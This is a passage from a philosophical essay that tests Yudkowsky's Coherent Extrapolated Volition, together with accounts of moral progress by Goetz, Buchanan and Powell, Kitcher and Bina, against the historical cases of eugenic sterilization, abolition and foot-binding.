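As for growing up together, eugenicists discussed their ideas constantly at international congresses and learned societies, but mostly with each other. The Supreme Court's decision concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman in Virginia. Officials said that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. In fact, she had become pregnant after a rape, and her daughter later did well at school. Even the lawyer who was supposed to defend her favored sterilization. If the people who made such decisions had grown up with Carrie Buck as an equal, they would have had trouble believing she was feeble-minded.

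CEV would include a woman labeled "feeble-minded" from the beginning, because Yudkowsky's proposal starts with everyone. In a real society, someone usually decides who is competent to take part, and the opinions of people given that label didn't count. The false belief used to justify sterilizing them was also used to exclude them from the discussion that might have corrected it.

### Did people become wiser?

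Phil Goetz, in *Value evolution*, doubts that wisdom has contributed much to moral change. He argues that people who find CEV attractive assume that morality has improved, that reflection improved it, and that reflection is bringing us closer to a stable set of values. He thinks there can be no evidence for the first claim, because a society that thought other values were better would already have adopted them, so every society will find its own values best. He thinks the evidence is against the other two.

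According to Goetz, people adopt a moral advance when it benefits those in power. He says that the northern United States turned against slavery because its short growing season made it cheaper to hire workers when farmers needed them, and that new farm machines would soon have made slavery unprofitable in the South too.

His readers found a lot wrong with this history. Machines didn't pick most American cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Northern factories could have used slaves all year round. And winter can't explain why many tropical colonies abolished slavery before the United States did.

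Historians have debated a more careful version of the same idea. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery when the sugar colonies were in decline and no longer worth protecting. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain turned against it, so abolition seriously damaged British interests. If Drescher is right, economic advantage can't fully explain abolition, though it may have affected who supported it and when.

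Goetz's general point doesn't depend on his account of the Civil War. Wounded national pride contributed to the end of foot-binding, and the loss of the American colonies helped to start the campaign against the slave trade, but neither gave anyone a better understanding of foot-binding or slavery.

One of his readers replies that CEV starts from the values people have now and does not predict how they will change. This reply defends the hypothetical version of the test, under which a change can pass whatever caused it. But it weakens the evidential reading, which needs grounds for thinking that the conditions are reliable. If abolition had happened because people learned more and thought longer, that would be some evidence that learning and thinking lead to better values. If it happened for other reasons, we have only our own guess that wiser people would have approved of it, and we already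 approve of it ourselves.

Anderson's approach is more promising because it looks for good causes of moral change in the actual history. We can say that a judge shouldn't hear a case about his own property before we know who ought to win. Slaveholders made the rules about slavery and profited from them, so we can likewise trust those rules less. Slaves also had an interest in the outcome, but Parliament had long been hearing from the planters, so its information became less one-sided when it also had to consider the people they owned. That gives us some reason to trust the change without first assuming that slavery is wrong, though we do have to assume that the slaves were entitled to a hearing.

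Goetz may well be right that values aren't approaching a stable state. He suggests that the warrior virtues of the *Iliad* were closer to stability than Christian ethics has ever been, because a morality that requires people to love their enemies is much harder to live by consistently. But this matters only if stability is a sign of improvement. A society of contented warriors might never feel any need to change, and most of us wouldn't think it better for that reason.

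### A visitor from 1800

Yudkowsky thinks that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified an American from 1800. A reader of *Value evolution* expects visitors from the past to be more surprised than horrified. He thinks the slaves and gladiators of ancient Rome would horrify us, but a Roman who visited us would mostly be surprised that we could feed everyone without slaves and keep order without cruel punishments, because Romans accepted slavery and cruel punishments as the only way to avoid something worse. Another reader doubts this. He imagines a visitor disgusted by interracial marriage, women in authority over men, and unashamed single mothers, and suggests asking a racist grandmother how the past would see us.

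Both readers seem to be partly right, and the first condition helps to separate their examples. If a visitor thinks that courts would collapse if women became judges, watching a woman judge at work could correct him. But if he is disgusted by interracial marriage itself, he might still be disgusted after meeting many happy couples. We can tell him that he would feel differently if he had grown up with us, but his contemporaries could say the same to us.

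Suppose he stops on the way, in 1930. He is horrified to find that women can vote and that surgeons are sterilizing people without their consent. We think he is wrong about the first and right about the second, so we can't learn much from his horror about whether the future has gone wrong. Nor can we take reassurance from Yudkowsky's warning that a good future would shock us, since eugenicists could have told the visitor that he was just behind the times.

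### Growing inclusion

Buchanan and Powell begin with examples that most people already accept as progress and sort them into ten types. They think the most important type is perhaps growing inclusion, their version of the expanding circle. British abolition is a clear example. Foot-binding falls under another type, "proper moralization", in which people rightly come to see something they used to permit as wrong.

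Inclusion explains little about foot-binding. Mothers who bound their daughters' feet usually loved them, so the girls were never outside the circle of concern. Inclusion seems to explain more about eugenics, which treated millions of people as if they mattered less. But eugenicists also claimed to be widening the circle by protecting future generations, and Buchanan and Powell themselves count recognizing duties to future generations as an improvement in our understanding of justice. To explain why eugenics wasn't progress, we need to say both who deserves concern and what may be done to some people for the sake of others.

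Buchanan and Powell accept that widening the moral circle can be a mistake, as when people credit lifeless objects with human or superhuman powers. But the word "proper" in their term "proper moralization" means we can apply the term only after deciding that the new rule is a good one, and the four conditions were meant to let us avoid that decision.

Buchanan and Powell also propose conditions much closer to the four. They say that we should trust judgments about progress more when people have good information, hear other points of view, know how norms have changed before, and guard against predictable biases. Eugenics fails this test badly, because the people it harmed had almost no say and the public trusted the wrong experts. Real societies can partly meet these conditions, so we can ask how well informed the supporters of a 1927 law were without imagining what they would have become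 in a thousand years. But this part of the account assumes that the people a rule affects should be able to challenge it as equals. Someone who believes in natural slavery would reject this at once, though they probably wouldn't object to learning more facts.

### Whose problems?

Philip Kitcher's idea that progress consists in solving problems fits the end of foot-binding better than any of the other accounts. Parents had a problem that none of them could solve alone, and the marriage pledges solved it without anyone needing a theory of the ideal society or even a new opinion about pain.

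Slavery is harder to judge, because a planter and a slave would have named different problems. Bina reports that Kitcher wants people to be free to express themselves democratically about decisions that may affect them. With this addition, Kitcher needn't count a better way to prevent slave revolts as progress, since the slaves would say that the problem was slavery. He can also explain what was wrong with eugenics. Poverty and crime were real problems, but eugenicists treated Carrie Buck as a problem too, without asking her.

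The verdicts depend mostly on the addition, however, and it makes the moral assumption that everyone's problems count. CEV makes a similar assumption by starting with everyone, but the conditions of knowing more and thinking faster do not. Kitcher's account also depends on people recognizing their problems. A woman who was proud of her tiny feet might have seen her daughter's unbound feet as the problem. The four conditions have an advantage here because her extrapolated self could disagree with her.

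Kitcher thinks progress can happen without anyone solving a problem on purpose. In a passage that Bina quotes, he describes a small, poor country that happens to be the only source of some substance. New technology creates worldwide demand for it, and the citizens become richer and able to do much more with their lives. Kitcher counts this as progress, and thinks that most past progress was blind or accidental. If that is true, Goetz is right about the causes of moral change but wrong to think they rule out improvement.

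### Agency

The philosopher Federico Bina (2023) proposes a single test in *Agency in Progress*. A social change is moral progress if it increases people's agency or results from their exercising it better. He defines agency, roughly, as the ability to imagine different goals and ways of reaching them, to revise one's values in light of new information, and to act on them without being ruled by habit, bias or social pressure.

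Abolition passes easily on both counts. Bina denies that a change to slavery could be progress even if the masters were kind and everyone was content, perhaps because they couldn't imagine anything else. The end of foot-binding passes because women who can walk have more choices. It does less well as an exercise of agency, since many families gave up the custom for fear of what others would think. Compulsory sterilization fails because it took away one of the most important choices people have.

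Accidental changes can also count as progress under the test. Bina describes how the Black Death killed so many people in Europe that workers became scarce, which raised their wages and weakened the lords' power over them. By his standard, these changes were progress, although nobody intended them and the plague itself was a catastrophe.

These verdicts are clear and mostly plausible, but they depend on treating agency as the value that matters. Bina thinks that equality and well-being are important because, and only when, they increase agency. A eugenicist could argue that a cleverer population would have more agency, and that this gain justified sterilizing a few people. Bina can reply that agency in his sense includes respect for the autonomy of others, and he cites research in which people with more agency are more tolerant. But he then needs a rule against sacrificing one person's agency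 for everyone else's, which is a further moral commitment.

Animals are a problem too. Bina considers a view on which only beings capable of agency give rise to moral value. He says that a natural disaster that killed huge numbers of animals before humans existed wouldn't count as moral regress, or any other kind. The man who gave up beef because he cared about the suffering of cattle would probably disagree. The four conditions don't settle the question until we know what his extrapolated self thinks.

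Bina's idea of agency looks a lot like the first three conditions. Someone who can revise his values when he learns something new, and who isn't ruled by habits he would reject, is already somewhat closer to his extrapolated self. But Bina wants real people to have more of these abilities, while CEV depends only on what people would want if they had more of them. Suppose the extrapolated selves of a devout village, after learning and thinking a great deal, want their children to lead obedient and contented lives with few choices. A change in that direction would then count as progress under the four conditions. Bina would disagree, because he says agency is one of the things progress should increase.
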